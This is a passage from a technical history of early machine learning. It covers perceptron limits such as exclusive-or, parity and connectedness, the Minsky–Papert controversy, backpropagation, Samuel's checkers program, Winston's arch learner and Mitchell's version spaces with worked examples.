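"A or B but not both", or exclusive-or, shows what the theorem's condition rules out. With true and false again written as +1 and −1, suppose that some weights worked:

- The sum must be positive when only one input is true: w₀ + w_A − w_B > 0 and w₀ − w_A + w_B > 0. Adding these gives w₀ > 0.
- The sum must be negative when the inputs agree: w₀ + w_A + w_B < 0 and w₀ − w_A − w_B < 0. Adding these gives w₀ < 0.
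- No number is both positive and negative, so no such weights exist.

If the perceptron rule is applied to the exclusive-or cases in the order of the table above, the unit gets all four wrong and its weights return to zero, so the same four mistakes repeat on every pass. Some choices of weights get three cases right, but no choice gets all four right.

A single threshold unit can compute 14 of the 16 possible functions of two binary inputs. The share falls quickly as inputs are added, to 104 of 256 for three inputs and 1,882 of 65,536 for four. Some simple rules are among the functions it cannot compute, including the three-clause rule for Quinlan's Saturday mornings when each attribute value has its own weight. On sunny days, normal humidity with wind makes a morning suitable and high humidity without wind does not, so the weights for the first pair of values must have the greater total.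 On rainy days the classes are reversed, so the second pair must have the greater total, and no set of weights can meet both requirements.

A second layer removes the problem. Exclusive-or needs only one *hidden unit*, a unit between the inputs and the output, which fires when both inputs are true and then strongly inhibits the output unit. McCulloch and Pitts had already shown how to wire such a net by hand. But the perceptron rule requires the correct answer for each unit it trains, and the examples give one only for the output unit.

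### Parity and connectedness

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT examined a much more capable machine than a single unit in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). They let each association unit compute any function of the retinal points connected to it, and kept the single output unit that adds up the association units' weighted outputs. But they connected each association unit to only part of the retina, and called the largest number of points connected to any one unit the *order* of the perceptron. Without some such limit, asking what the machine can compute would be pointless, since one association unit connected to the whole retina could compute the answer by itself.

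*Parity* is whether the number of active points is odd; for two points it is exclusive-or. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron computing parity needs at least one association unit connected to every point on the retina. Suppose a perceptron of order k, in which no unit is connected to more than k points, computes parity on n points. Shuffling the points does not change the parity, so averaging the weighted sum over all shuffles preserves its sign. This average depends only on m, the number of active points, and is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. As m goes from 0 to n, the sign must flip n times, which requires a polynomial of degree at least n. So k must be at least n.

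*Connectedness* is the question of whether the active points form a single figure. The order needed to answer it grows without limit as the retina grows, and on a retina of 100 × 100 points some units must each take input from many hundreds of points. Minsky and Papert also considered units that take input only from a small disc of the retina. The argument for these units uses three long parallel bars. At each end, a short link joins the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom one.

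If both links go to the top bar, the bottom bar is separate, so the weighted sum must be negative. Moving only the left link down connects all three bars, so it must raise the sum above zero, and so must moving only the right link down. No unit receives input from both ends, so when both links move down, the two increases add up and the perceptron classifies the figure as connected, although the top bar is now separate. The two ends act as the two inputs of exclusive-or.

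An ordinary program can easily solve either problem. To test connectedness, it can find one active point, mark all the points joined to it, and check whether any remain. Minsky and Papert stressed this contrast, which favoured step-by-step computation. David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that people cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, or easily tell which of the two spiral patterns on the cover of *Perceptrons* is connected. His reply partly defends the perceptron as a model of human perception, and Rosenblatt (1962) had called it "first and foremost a brain model", but the reply does little to defend the perceptron as a general learning machine.

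Widrow later considered the limits of a single unit partly a strength, because they help it to generalise. A device that can represent every function can fit any set of examples, which leaves nothing to guide its answers on new cases. In the terms of Mitchell's 1980 argument, the restriction to linearly separable functions is an inductive bias.

### Did the book end perceptron research?

In the usual story, Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* ended work on perceptrons. Mitchell says that the book "put the kibosh on" this work and that researchers then turned to symbolic descriptions. Papert was less comfortable with this account. In *One AI or Many?*, an essay on The Daily Papert that he wrote after the revival of neural networks, he calls it a romantic story with "fairytale resonances" and says he has been given a part in it.

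The dates Olazaran assembled do not fit the usual story well. Widrow's group had moved on to adaptive filters and antennas by the mid-1960s. A group at the Stanford Research Institute, which had built a perceptron-like machine named Minos, ran out of money for it in 1966 and turned to robotics. Rosenblatt was still working when the book came out, on Tobermory, a perceptron meant to see, hear and speak, but he could not find money for a large project. He died in a boating accident in 1971.

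Marvin Denicoff, then at ONR, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract bigger grants "well before" the book. He said ONR gave 40 or 50 thousand dollars at a time, while the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency could give millions. Denicoff thought Rosenblatt never attracted such sums because he was not offering large practical benefits. Olazaran adds that the agency had already chosen symbolic AI. A Cornell colleague remembered much larger grants than Denicoff did, hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and blamed their loss on the Mansfield Amendment, which from 1970 required the Pentagon's research to have a military use. Neither Denicoff nor the colleague blamed Minsky and Papert.

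*Perceptrons* seems to have been the final blow to a field that was already in decline, partly because of Minsky and Papert themselves. Minsky had argued against perceptrons at conferences since the late 1950s and in print in 1961, and researchers interviewed by Olazaran confirmed that these arguments did damage long before the book appeared in 1969. Money was part of the motive. Minsky recalled that perceptron groups were seeking funds for bigger machines that did not seem to be getting anywhere, and Papert admitted that there was "some hostility" behind the research.

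The theorems in Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* concern machines with one layer of adjustable weights. For deeper networks, Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement" that extending the theory to them would be sterile, and they invited others to confirm or reject it. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that people still read the book as a refutation of neural networks in general because symbolic AI was by then winning the funding and the authority.

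That explains the exaggerated reading better than it explains the decline itself. Olazaran works in a school of sociology that treats technical superiority as the outcome of a controversy, never as its cause. Yet by his own account, all three groups tried to train networks with several adjustable layers, and none found a good method. Rosenblatt had listed the lack of an efficient way to train the earlier layers among his open problems in 1962. The field faced a real technical obstacle, though more money might have given researchers time to look for a solution.

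### Backpropagation, 1986

The psychologist David Rumelhart, with Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, brought a solution to wide notice in *Nature* in 1986. Others had found versions of it earlier, among them Paul Werbos in a thesis of 1974. The method, *backpropagation*, replaces the sudden jump of the threshold unit with a smooth S-shaped curve f, so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the output. Take a network with one layer of hidden units and one output unit, and write s for a unit's weighted sum. For each example:

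1. Compute every unit's output f(s), from the inputs forward.
2. Give the output unit the error signal δ = (y − f(s))·f′(s), where f′ is the slope of the curve.
3. Give each hidden unit j the signal δ_j = f′(s_j)·v_j·δ, where v_j is the weight of its connection to the output unit.
4. Change every weight by η times the δ of the unit it leads to, times the signal that it carried.

Step 3 assigns error to hidden units, which the perceptron rule could not do. A hidden unit has no correct answer of its own, so its share of the error is calculated from how strongly it influenced the output. With a hard threshold, the slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so the calculation would give no weight changes. For a single linear unit, the procedure reduces to Widrow and Hoff's 1960 rule.

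Backpropagation has no guarantee like Novikoff's. It adjusts the weights to reduce the error and may stop at a poor solution. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar give a reason not to expect a perfect method. In 1992 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest published a proof that deciding whether any weights fit a given set of examples is NP-complete, even for a network of two hidden threshold units and one output unit. No known algorithm solves every case of such a problem in a reasonable time. The result concerns the worst case, and many practical cases turned out to be manageable.

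According to *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM, the revival took place largely outside the leading AI laboratories, whose textbooks no longer covered neural networks by the 1980s. Its first prominent success was in reading handwritten digits. Bell Labs began that work in the mid-1980s with data from the US Postal Service, and in 1996 NCR built the resulting technology into its check-reading machines for banks.

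## Learning to evaluate positions: Samuel's checkers program

Samuel, an electrical engineer, doubted that randomly wired nets would soon lead to practical learning machines. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) distinguishes two approaches. The first trains a random net by reward and punishment, and might eventually produce a general-purpose learner. The second builds the equivalent of a highly organised net that can learn only certain things and must be reprogrammed for each new task. Samuel chose the second because the computers of the day could already run it. McCulloch had compared the digital computer to the nervous system of a flatworm, but Samuel thought the comparison did not fit the nets of Farley and Clark or Rosenblatt, because a worm's nervous system is quite highly organised.

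Samuel had a checkers program running on an IBM 701 in 1952. In 1955 he completed a version that learned, and he demonstrated it on television in February 1956. He preferred checkers to chess because its simpler rules let him concentrate more on learning. Even so, he estimated that exploring every path through the game would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of move, which would take 10²¹ centuries at three choices per nanosecond. A program therefore has to evaluate positions before the game ends, and Samuel wanted his program to learn how to evaluate them.

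### Looking ahead and scoring positions

The program chooses a move by generating its own legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its answers to those replies, and so on. One move by one side is a *ply*. The 1959 program usually looked at least three plies ahead, continued while captures were pending, and always stopped at twenty. It then scored the positions it had reached with a *scoring polynomial*, a weighted sum like the one inside a perceptron:

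score = w₁ · (term 1) + w₂ · (term 2) + …

Each term measures one side's advantage over the other in some respect. The most important is piece advantage, which counts a king as worth one and a half ordinary men. Others measure control of the centre or mobility, which is the number of squares to which a side can move.

The program chooses its move by *minimax*, which takes the opponent's choices into account by working backwards from the ends of the branches. A position takes the highest score among its successors if the program is to move, and the lowest if the opponent is to move. Suppose the program can play A or B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The replies to A lead to scores of +3 and +5, and the replies to B lead to +1 and +9. The opponent would choose +3 after A and +1 after B, so the program plays A even though +9 is the highest score. The *backed-up score* of the current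 position is then +3.

The program could have skipped one of those four positions. Once it has calculated that A is worth +3 and that one reply to B leads to +1, it can ignore the other reply, because the opponent can already hold B to +1 or less. *Alpha-beta pruning* applies this reasoning throughout the tree. It tracks the score each side can already guarantee itself and abandons a branch as soon as one side would refuse to enter it. The chosen move is always as good as the one a full minimax search would find.

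Alpha-beta pruning greatly reduces the number of positions a program must examine. Samuel (1967), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, considered a game with eight moves in every position. With ideal pruning, a ten-ply search examines about 66,000 positions, which took his computer about five minutes. Without pruning, it examines about a billion, which would have taken over 1,000 hours. Pruning is ideal only if the program always examines the best move first, so Samuel added short preliminary searches to put the most promising moves first. In real games, this reduced the effective number of moves per position from about 6 to 2.6. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* credits Samuel with introducing alpha-beta pruning on the 701, but his 1959 paper does not describe it. In 1967 he credited John McCarthy with the name and wrote that McCarthy and his students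 at MIT had investigated the method extensively.

### Remembering positions

Samuel's simpler method was *rote learning*. The program saved positions from its games together with their backed-up scores, and looked them up in later games. This does more than save time, as a program that always searches three plies ahead can illustrate:

1. In one game the program reaches position P, searches three plies beyond it, and stores P with the backed-up score.
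2. In a later game it is at position Q, and P turns up at the end of its three-ply search.
3. Instead of applying the polynomial to P, it uses the stored score, which already takes account of three more plies.
4. If P lies on the best line of play, the score of Q now rests on six plies of look-ahead. The program stores Q with that score, and a later search that ends at Q can reach nine.

Early versions failed because they lacked what Samuel called a sense of direction. Two kings almost always beat one, so a program with enough stored positions would rate nearly every move as winning and could keep making pointless moves. Samuel solved this by slightly reducing the size of a score each time the program backed it up by one ply. A quick win then scores higher than a slow one, and a losing program chooses moves that delay the loss.

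The program also had to delete some of its stored positions. Each position had an age, which rose by one about every 20 moves and halved whenever the program used the position. The program deleted any position that reached a fixed maximum age. Samuel based this forgetting scheme on his reflections about the frailty of human memory.

By 1959 the memory tape held about 53,000 positions. The program had learned to play very good openings and to recognise most won and lost endings many moves in advance, but its middle game had hardly improved. Middle-game positions vary so much that stored ones seldom recur, and Samuel estimated that he would need at least twenty times as many positions to make a real difference. He rated this version a better-than-average novice.

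### Learning the weights

Samuel's second method, learning by generalisation, adjusts the weights of the polynomial instead of storing positions, so experience with one position affects the score of every other. He ran the program as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights during play, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights, and if Alpha lost, it received a black mark. After three black marks, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to force it to try a different approach.

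The difficulty is that Alpha has nothing to correct its scores with except the same imperfect polynomial. Samuel's answer was that looking ahead makes a score more trustworthy. The program can therefore treat the score it gets after searching as a correction to the one it got without searching. The procedure after each pair of moves is:

1. Take the score that the polynomial gave directly to Alpha's previous position.
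2. Search ahead from the present position and find its backed-up score.
3. Subtract the first score from the second. Samuel called the difference *delta*.
4. For each term, check whether its contribution to the earlier score had the same sign as delta, and update a running correlation between the two signs.
5. Reset the weights according to the correlations, giving the term with the largest correlation a fixed maximum weight. If a correlation is negative, reverse the sign of the term's weight.

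In step 4, the correlation C shifts a fraction 1/N of the way towards +1 if the signs agree, or towards −1 if they disagree. N starts at 16 and rises in stages to 256, so single moves matter less as the evidence builds up. In step 5, if one correlation is at least n times but less than n + 1 times another, its weight is 2ⁿ times the other's.

In this example update, the program has only two adjustable terms and a maximum weight of 2. Both sides have equal pieces, so piece advantage contributes nothing.

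| | Mobility | Centre control |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation before | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Weight before | 1 | 2 |
| Value of the term in the earlier position | +4 | −1 |
| Contribution to the score | +4 | −2 |
| Correlation after | 0.20 + (1 − 0.20)/16 = 0.25 | 0.30 + (−1 − 0.30)/16 ≈ 0.22 |
| Weight after | 2 | 1 |

The earlier score was 4 − 2 = +2. If the backed-up score is now +8, delta is +6, which suggests that the earlier score was too low. Mobility pulled it in the right direction and centre control in the wrong one, so mobility takes the lead. With the new weights the same position would score 8 − 1 = +7. (The weights that Samuel printed after 42 games are much further apart than his stated rule implies, ranging from 2¹⁸ for a correlation of 0.45 to 2⁴ for one of 0.10.)

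The program also chose which terms to use. Samuel gave it 38 terms besides piece advantage, and 16 of them were active at any time. After each move, the program gave a mark to the active term with the lowest correlation. When a term had eight marks, the program moved it to the bottom of the reserve list and replaced it with the term at the top.

Some of the 38 terms were logical combinations of simpler ones, such as "A and B" or "A and not B". Samuel added them because a plain weighted sum gives each term a fixed weight, regardless of the values of the others. The same restriction keeps a single threshold unit from computing exclusive-or. Combining his 27 simple terms in every possible pair would have added 1,404 terms, so he tried only a few. These did well, making up six of the twelve leading terms, including the first, in the printed list after 42 games.

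### Two series of 28 games

Alpha started the first series of 28 games with 16 arbitrarily chosen terms of equal weight. It won 16 games and lost 12. It played extremely poorly for the first seven games, then improved. Fairly good amateurs who tried the program during the third set of seven called it "tricky but beatable". But at least 20 different terms held the largest weight at some point, and two of them regained it with their signs reversed.

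Samuel had already removed one source of instability. At first the program saved the score it had used to choose a move, changed the weights, and then compared the saved score with one computed from the new weights. This caused an oscillation like that in an electrical circuit with a long delay in its feedback loop. The oscillation stopped when he made the program recompute the saved score after every change of weights. The first series revealed four more faults.

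| Fault | Repair |
|---|---|
| Bad moves by the opponent raised delta and misled the program | When delta is positive, adjust only the terms whose contributions have the opposite sign to the whole score |
| New terms came in too often and took the lead on little evidence | Introduce one every 32 moves instead of every 8 |
| The program ignored small deltas, so the position just before a spectacular move received the credit | Keep the earlier position for comparison until delta is large enough, then make the correction for that position |
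| Beta could adopt Alpha's weights after a lucky win | Require Alpha to win a majority of games first |

The third fault is an example of the *credit assignment* problem. A capture that decides the game may be possible only because of quiet moves made much earlier, and a learner has to work out which of them deserve the credit. Samuel wrote that nobody had yet devised a precise way to do this. His repair assigned credit to earlier positions, but he noted that it could now credit a position that came too early.

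In the first 28 games of the new series, Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6, and the weights were much steadier. The improvement in results is hard to interpret because Beta adopted Alpha's weights less often than before, partly by design and partly because a programming error disabled the copying for some games. Alpha was therefore often playing an out-of-date version of itself. Samuel pointed out that the results of the two series were not strictly comparable.

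Rote learning led to conventional openings and competent endings, while generalisation led to a good middle game and weak openings. After 28 games, the generalising program still could not win with two kings against one when the lone king sat in a double corner. Samuel concluded that rote learning helps most when a move's results are long delayed or when play requires highly specialised techniques.

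### A score can be consistent and still be wrong

Samuel's comparison of successive scores became an important idea in its own right. Richard Sutton gave the name *temporal-difference learning* to methods that correct each prediction by the one that follows it, instead of waiting for the final result. Sutton called Samuel's program "the earliest and best-known use" of such a method. Tesauro likewise lists it among the programs that assign credit by the difference between successive predictions. For a weighted sum, the simplest modern version is Widrow and Hoff's rule with the next prediction in place of the correct answer:

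w becomes w + η(V′ − V)x

Here x is the list of terms for a position, V is its score and V′ is the score of the next position. Samuel's own rule was cruder, since it mainly used the sign of the difference.

Replacing the correct answer with another prediction carries a risk, which Samuel described in a footnote as a "logical fallacy". The program might keep only terms that have nothing to do with good play, such as the number of squares on the board. Every position would then have the same score, so delta would always be zero, but the scores would be useless for choosing a move. Samuel said the piece-advantage term, whose weight the program could not change, prevented this.

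A fixed weight makes such a failure less likely, but the adjustable terms can still cancel the fixed one. If another term rises and falls with piece advantage, giving that term a negative weight of the right size will make the total nearly constant again. The program uses the result of the game only afterwards, to determine whether Beta copies Alpha's weights or Alpha receives a black mark, and never to calculate delta.

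This suggests a second explanation for why Alpha sometimes kept losing and needed its largest weight set to zero. Samuel thought the program was stuck on a minor peak, a set of weights that no small change would improve. It may instead have been drifting towards scores that were consistent but had less and less to do with winning. The published games do not show which explanation is right. Later temporal-difference programs avoid this drift by adjusting the last prediction of each game towards the actual result. One of them, Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, played about 300,000 games of backgammon against itself and by 1992 could compete with professional players, according to IBM.

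### Learning from master games

In his 1967 paper, Samuel turned to expert examples, about 250,000 positions from published games between strong players, most of them from draws, which he had put on magnetic tape. For each position, the program rated all the legal moves and compared its ratings with the recorded move. This let it process 300 to 600 moves a minute, compared with about one a minute in play, and it no longer had to work out which earlier move deserved the credit.

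Samuel also replaced the weighted sum with *signature tables*, an idea he credited to Arnold Griffith, a graduate student at MIT. A signature table has a separate entry for every combination of values of a few terms, so the worth of one term can depend on the others. Because the number of entries multiplies with each added term, a single table could not cover all the terms. In his main test, Samuel divided 27 terms among nine tables of three. In each table, one term could take three values, one five and one seven, making 3 × 5 × 7 = 105 entries. The outputs of these nine tables selected entries in three further tables, whose outputs selected an entry in a final table, which gave the score.

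The program filled in the entries by counting. Each combination of values has two totals, A and D. If a position offers n moves besides the book move, the combination that the book move produces gains n in A, and the combination that each of the other moves produces gains 1 in D. The value of an entry is:

(A − D) / (A + D)

Suppose a combination has occurred once with a book move that had eight alternatives, and three times with moves the book did not recommend. Then A is 8, D is 3, and the value is 5/11, or about 0.45.

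Samuel compared the tables with the weighted sum using a similar formula, (L − H)/(L + H), where L counts the alternatives that the program rated below the expert's book move and H counts those it rated equal or higher. The tables reached 0.48 after about 184,000 book moves, while the weighted sum stopped improving at 0.26 after about 50,000. This means that the tables rated 74 per cent of the alternatives below the book move, and the weighted sum 63 per cent. The program searched only one ply ahead in this test unless a capture was pending, so the figures mostly reflect the scoring method.

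In a separate test on 895 moves, the tables rated the book move above every alternative 38 per cent of the time, and rated exactly one alternative as high or higher another 26 per cent of the time. Samuel added the two figures and estimated that the program would make an acceptable move 64 per cent of the time without looking ahead. His estimate assumes that the one alternative was usually as good as the book move. He did not say whether he had also used the 895 moves for training.

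### The win over Nealey and the strength of the program

The program became famous for a single game, its 1962 win over Robert Nealey, a blind player from Stamford, Connecticut. IBM's *Research News* described Nealey as a former state champion and one of the country's foremost players. Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the team behind the checkers program Chinook, re-examined the game in a 1997 book, reprinted in part in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*. He found that Nealey did not win the state title until 1966 and had not played in the leading tournaments. According to Schaeffer and Lake's *Solving the Game of Checkers* (1996), Nealey never ranked higher than the class just below master.

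The game was also less impressive than its reputation. Chinook's analysis shows that it was a draw until Nealey's sixteenth move, when he moved the last man guarding his back row and let the program get a king without giving anything up. Nine moves later the program made a serious mistake, which Samuel called a masterstroke in his notes. Nealey could then have drawn, but he missed the chance and afterwards praised the machine for a perfect ending.

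The program did worse in stronger tests. In a six-game match by mail the following year, Nealey won one game and drew five. In 1965 the program played four games each against Walter Hellman, the world champion, and his challenger Derek Oldbury, and lost all eight. Samuel reported that the four losses to Hellman came in games played by mail, and that the program also drew one hurried game with him across the board. Masters told Samuel that the program's main weakness was that it didn't keep to any strategy from one move to the next. He tried giving extra weight to the features that mattered most in the current position, but the results disappointed him.

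Drawing five games out of six with Nealey was still a considerable achievement for a program in the early 1960s. Samuel did not exaggerate it, and he apologised in private letters for the trouble the legend had caused. For years, journalists and even scientists wrote that computers were unbeatable at checkers. Schaeffer recalls that when an official of a Canadian funding agency was asked in 1992 why it had turned down his checkers research, the official asked whether Samuel hadn't solved the game thirty years earlier.

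Nobody had solved checkers until 2007, when Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues proved in *Checkers Is Solved* that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Their proof combined forward search with a database of the correct result for every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion positions. It did not depend on learning. The checkers program Chinook, which was far stronger than any human player by 1996, did not learn its scoring weights either. Schaeffer and Lake wrote that they chose its scoring terms and weights after long discussions with a checkers expert.

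### Inventing new terms

Samuel's program could choose among the terms on its list and set their weights, but it could not add to the list. Samuel had written the terms himself, with help from experts who found it hard to put their knowledge into words. He tried and failed to define some of the concepts they seemed to use. He found other useful terms more or less by accident. One of these, which measures how the pieces are spread about a diagonal of the board, has no counterpart in ordinary checkers lore.

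In 1959 Samuel thought a program ought to generate its own evaluation terms, but he had found no satisfactory way to make it do so. By 1967 he had better tables, faster search and a quarter of a million expert positions, but he judged that this goal was as far off as it had seemed in 1959.

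## Learning a concept as a search among descriptions

Samuel's checkers program stored what it learned as a set of numerical weights. Minsky and Papert (1971), in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, objected to this in both his program and perceptrons. They argued that each weight depends so heavily on the others that it has no meaning of its own, so the rest of a program has nothing to reason with. They wanted programs to store what they learn as descriptions. Such a program learns by searching the descriptions it can express for one that fits its examples. Psychologists had already observed people searching in this way.

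### Guessing a rule from cards

*A Study of Thinking* (1956), by Jerome Bruner, Jacqueline Goodnow and George Austin, describes experiments with 81 cards that varied in four attributes, each with three values. The attributes were the shape, colour and number of the figures on the card, and the number of borders around them. The experimenter chose a rule, such as "green squares", and showed one card that satisfied it. The person then picked other cards one at a time, heard whether each satisfied the rule, and tried to work out the rule in as few choices as possible. A rule that uses only "and" fixes each attribute at one of its three values or leaves it open. This gives 4⁴ − 1 = 255 rules, leaving out the one with no conditions, and the first card reduces them to 15.

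Bruner and his colleagues distinguished two basic strategies, which McGlynn (1967) describes in *Selection Strategies in Cooperative Group Concept Attainment*. A person who is *scanning* tests particular rules, either one at a time or by keeping all the surviving rules in mind at once. A person who is *focusing* tests attributes instead. The most careful form of focusing changes one attribute of the first card at a time. Suppose that card shows two green squares with one border, and the rule is "green squares":

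- Three green squares with one border: yes, so the number of figures does not matter.
- Two red squares with one border: no, so the figures must be green.
- Two green circles with one border: no, so they must be squares.
- Two green squares with two borders: yes, so borders do not matter.

Four choices are always enough to identify a rule of this kind, and the person has to remember only the first card and the result for each attribute. Changing several attributes at once is a gamble. A "yes" rules them all out, but after a "no" the person cannot tell which change was responsible.

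Focusing fails if the rule is "green or square". Suppose the person starts from a card with green squares. When the colour changes, the figures are still squares, and when the shape changes, they are still green. The answer is "yes" each time, so the person concludes that no attribute matters. Starting from a card that breaks the rule would work better, but McGlynn reports an experiment in which people were slower to learn to choose such cards. According to Snow (1968), the 1956 book was the first to note that intelligent adults who handle "and" rules efficiently become confused by "or" rules.

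McGlynn gave pairs of people five kinds of rule. The easiest was "A and B", the second hardest was "A if and only if B", and the hardest was exclusive-or. The two hardest are also the only functions of two inputs that a single threshold unit cannot compute. Bruner and his colleagues had thought that people turn from scanning to focusing partly because of the load on memory. But letting McGlynn's pairs use pencil and paper changed neither their performance nor their strategies.

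### Winston's arch

Patrick Winston, a doctoral student of Minsky's at MIT, wrote a program that learned about structures made of toy blocks. His thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (1970), became the model for the symbolic approach that, according to Mitchell, dominated the 1970s.

Winston's program turned a line drawing into a network. The nodes stood for blocks, and the labelled links stood for relations that Winston had built in, such as "supports" and "touches". To learn a concept, the program stored the network of the first example, compared each later scene with it, and changed the stored network to account for the most important difference. Minsky and Papert describe how the program learned "arch" from four scenes.

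| Scene | Teacher's answer | Main difference from the stored description | Change to the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A brick lying across two upright bricks | arch | (nothing stored yet) | store the network |
| 2. The same, with the uprights pushed together | not an arch | the uprights touch | the uprights *must not* touch |
| 3. The top brick no longer rests on the uprights | not an arch | the support relations are missing | the uprights *must* support the top |
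| 4. A wedge lies across the uprights | arch | the top is a wedge, not a brick | the top may be any prism |

Scenes 2 and 3 are what Winston called *near misses*, examples that fall outside the concept but differ only slightly from the stored description. In a 2010 lecture recorded by MIT OpenCourseWare, he used the missing support relations to explain the term. If a scene differs from an arch in only one respect and is not an arch, that respect must be essential. A heap of bricks is not an arch either, but it differs in so many ways that the program would learn almost nothing from it. In Bruner's terms, the teacher does the careful focusing for the program.

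For scene 4, the program instead searched its memory for the smallest class that contained both bricks and wedges, and found "prism". If the scene had shown a pyramid on top, the smallest class would have been "object", and the program would have accepted any object as the top.

The method relies on a teacher who already knows the concept and chooses the scenes and their order with care. Suppose the second scene has a wedge on top and uprights that touch. It differs from the first scene in two ways, and the program has to use a built-in ranking of differences to guess which one matters. If it chose the shape of the top, it would conclude that the top must be a brick, and a later arch with a wedge would contradict this. If the teacher had shown an acceptable arch with a wedge before this scene, the scene would have been a near miss with only one possible explanation.

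Minsky and Papert admitted all this. They wrote that examples in the wrong order could put the program "irreparably off the track", so that it might have to back up or restart. They replied that no teaching method works on every child either. That is a fair defence of the program as a model of a pupil, but it does not help anyone whose examples come from a laboratory or an archive instead of a teacher.

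Winston also influenced how researchers presented examples. Thomas Dietterich, talking to Mitchell in the podcast *Machine Learning*, said that Winston had set the stage for programs that take one example, revise their hypothesis and wait for the next. The perceptron rule works in the same way. A program that keeps only one hypothesis must settle on one before it has the evidence to choose, which is why the order of the examples causes problems.

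### More general and more specific

Mitchell's remedy was to keep every hypothesis that agrees with the examples. He could do this without listing them all because hypotheses have an order. One hypothesis is *more general* than another if it accepts every case that the other accepts, and at least one more. In symbols, with h(x) = 1 when hypothesis h accepts case x:

h₁ ≥ h₂ if and only if, for every x in X, h₂(x) = 1 implies h₁(x) = 1.

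The definition refers to all possible cases, so the order does not depend on which examples the program has seen. The order is easy to check for single "and" clauses, because removing a condition makes a clause more general. For example, "humidity normal" is more general than "sunny and humidity normal". The order is only partial. "Sunny" and "humidity normal" each accept mornings that the other rejects, so neither is more general.

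The *version space* is the set of all hypotheses that classify every example so far correctly. Two boundaries are enough to describe it: S, the set of its most specific members, and G, the set of its most general ones. Any hypothesis between a member of S and a member of G also belongs to the version space. It accepts all the positive examples because the more specific member of S does, and it rejects all the negative ones because the more general member of G does.

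Mitchell's *candidate elimination* algorithm moves the two boundaries towards each other:

1. Start with S as the hypothesis that rejects everything and G as the one that accepts everything.
2. For a positive example, delete every member of G that rejects it. Replace each member of S that rejects it with the least general hypotheses that accept it and still lie below some member of G.
3. For a negative example, delete every member of S that accepts it. Replace each member of G that accepts it with the most general hypotheses that reject it and still lie above some member of S.
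4. Stop when S and G contain the same single hypothesis. If either boundary becomes empty, no hypothesis in the language fits the examples.

### Six Saturday mornings

Quinlan's table of Saturday mornings shows the strength and weakness of the method. If each hypothesis must be a single "and" clause, the program starts with 145 hypotheses.

| Row | Class | S | G | Hypotheses left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
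| Start | | reject everything | accept everything | 145 |
| 9 | P | sunny, humidity normal, no wind, cool | accept everything | 16 |
| 11 | P | sunny, humidity normal | accept everything | 4 |
| 1 | N | sunny, humidity normal | humidity normal | 2 |
| 2 | N | sunny, humidity normal | humidity normal | 2 |
| 5 | P | humidity normal | humidity normal | 1 |
| 6 | N | none | none | 0 |

Row 9 leaves 16 hypotheses because each of its four values may or may not be a condition. Row 11 is also suitable but has wind and a mild temperature, so neither wind nor temperature can be a condition. Row 1 is sunny but unsuitable, which rules out "accept everything" and "sunny" and leaves two hypotheses, both requiring normal humidity. Row 2 rules out nothing more, since both hypotheses already reject it.

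At this point the program, unlike Winston's, can separate the mornings it is sure about from the others. Both hypotheses reject the 18 mornings with high humidity and accept the 6 sunny ones with normal humidity. They differ only on the 12 overcast or rainy mornings with normal humidity, so the program can ask the teacher about one of those. Mitchell compares this to twenty questions. The best question is about an example that half of the remaining hypotheses accept. Bruner's careful focusers asked questions of this kind, one card at a time.

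Row 5, one of the 12 doubtful mornings, is suitable, so S generalizes to match G, and the program has converged on "humidity normal". The order of the rows does not affect the result, because the version space depends only on which examples it has to fit. According to Mitchell, this was the first symbolic learning algorithm with a proof that it would converge, and the first that could detect when it had finished.

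Row 6, a rainy, windy morning with normal humidity, is unsuitable, but the last hypothesis accepts it. That hypothesis is therefore eliminated, and the space is empty. The two earlier hypotheses had also agreed in rejecting all mornings with high humidity, but rows 3, 4 and 12 have high humidity and are suitable. Agreement among the surviving hypotheses guarantees a correct answer only if the language can express the concept, and no single "and" clause can express the concept behind this table.

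A wrong label does similar damage. Suppose that "humidity normal" really were the right concept. If the teacher marked row 1 as P by mistake, S would become "sunny" and row 2 would empty the space. A mistake in row 5 would be worse, because G would shrink to "sunny and humidity normal" and the program would report that it had found the answer. Plain candidate elimination discards a hypothesis at its first error, so Mitchell proposed keeping extra boundaries for the hypotheses that fit all but one of the examples, all but two, and so on. For the Saturday mornings the program would have to allow four exceptions, since the best single clause, "humidity normal", gets ten of the fourteen rows right.

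The boundaries can also become very large. Suppose a positive example has 40 yes-or-no attributes, all true, and 20 negative examples each make a different pair of attributes false, with no attribute in two pairs. A hypothesis must then require at least one attribute from every pair. The most general hypotheses require exactly one, so G contains 2²⁰ of them, or over a million. Kurt VanLehn's program Sierra, which learned procedures from examples, applied version spaces to a restricted first-order language. It took 30 hours to learn until a faster way of updating G reduced this to a few minutes.

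### Mitchell's argument for bias

The "and" clauses are too restrictive, but letting the program express every concept would make learning impossible, as Mitchell explained in his 1980 paper on bias. The Saturday mornings illustrate his argument.

1. Suppose that the language can express every possible concept. For the 36 possible mornings there are then 2³⁶ hypotheses, about 69 billion.
2. Suppose also that the program has only one ground for rejecting a hypothesis, namely that it disagrees with an example. Each new example then removes exactly half of those that remain, so the fourteen rows leave 2²².
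3. Take any morning that is not in the table and any surviving hypothesis. Another hypothesis gives the same answer for every other morning and the opposite answer for this one. It fits the examples equally well, so it has survived too.
4. The survivors therefore form pairs that disagree about the new morning, which is why exactly half of them call it suitable.
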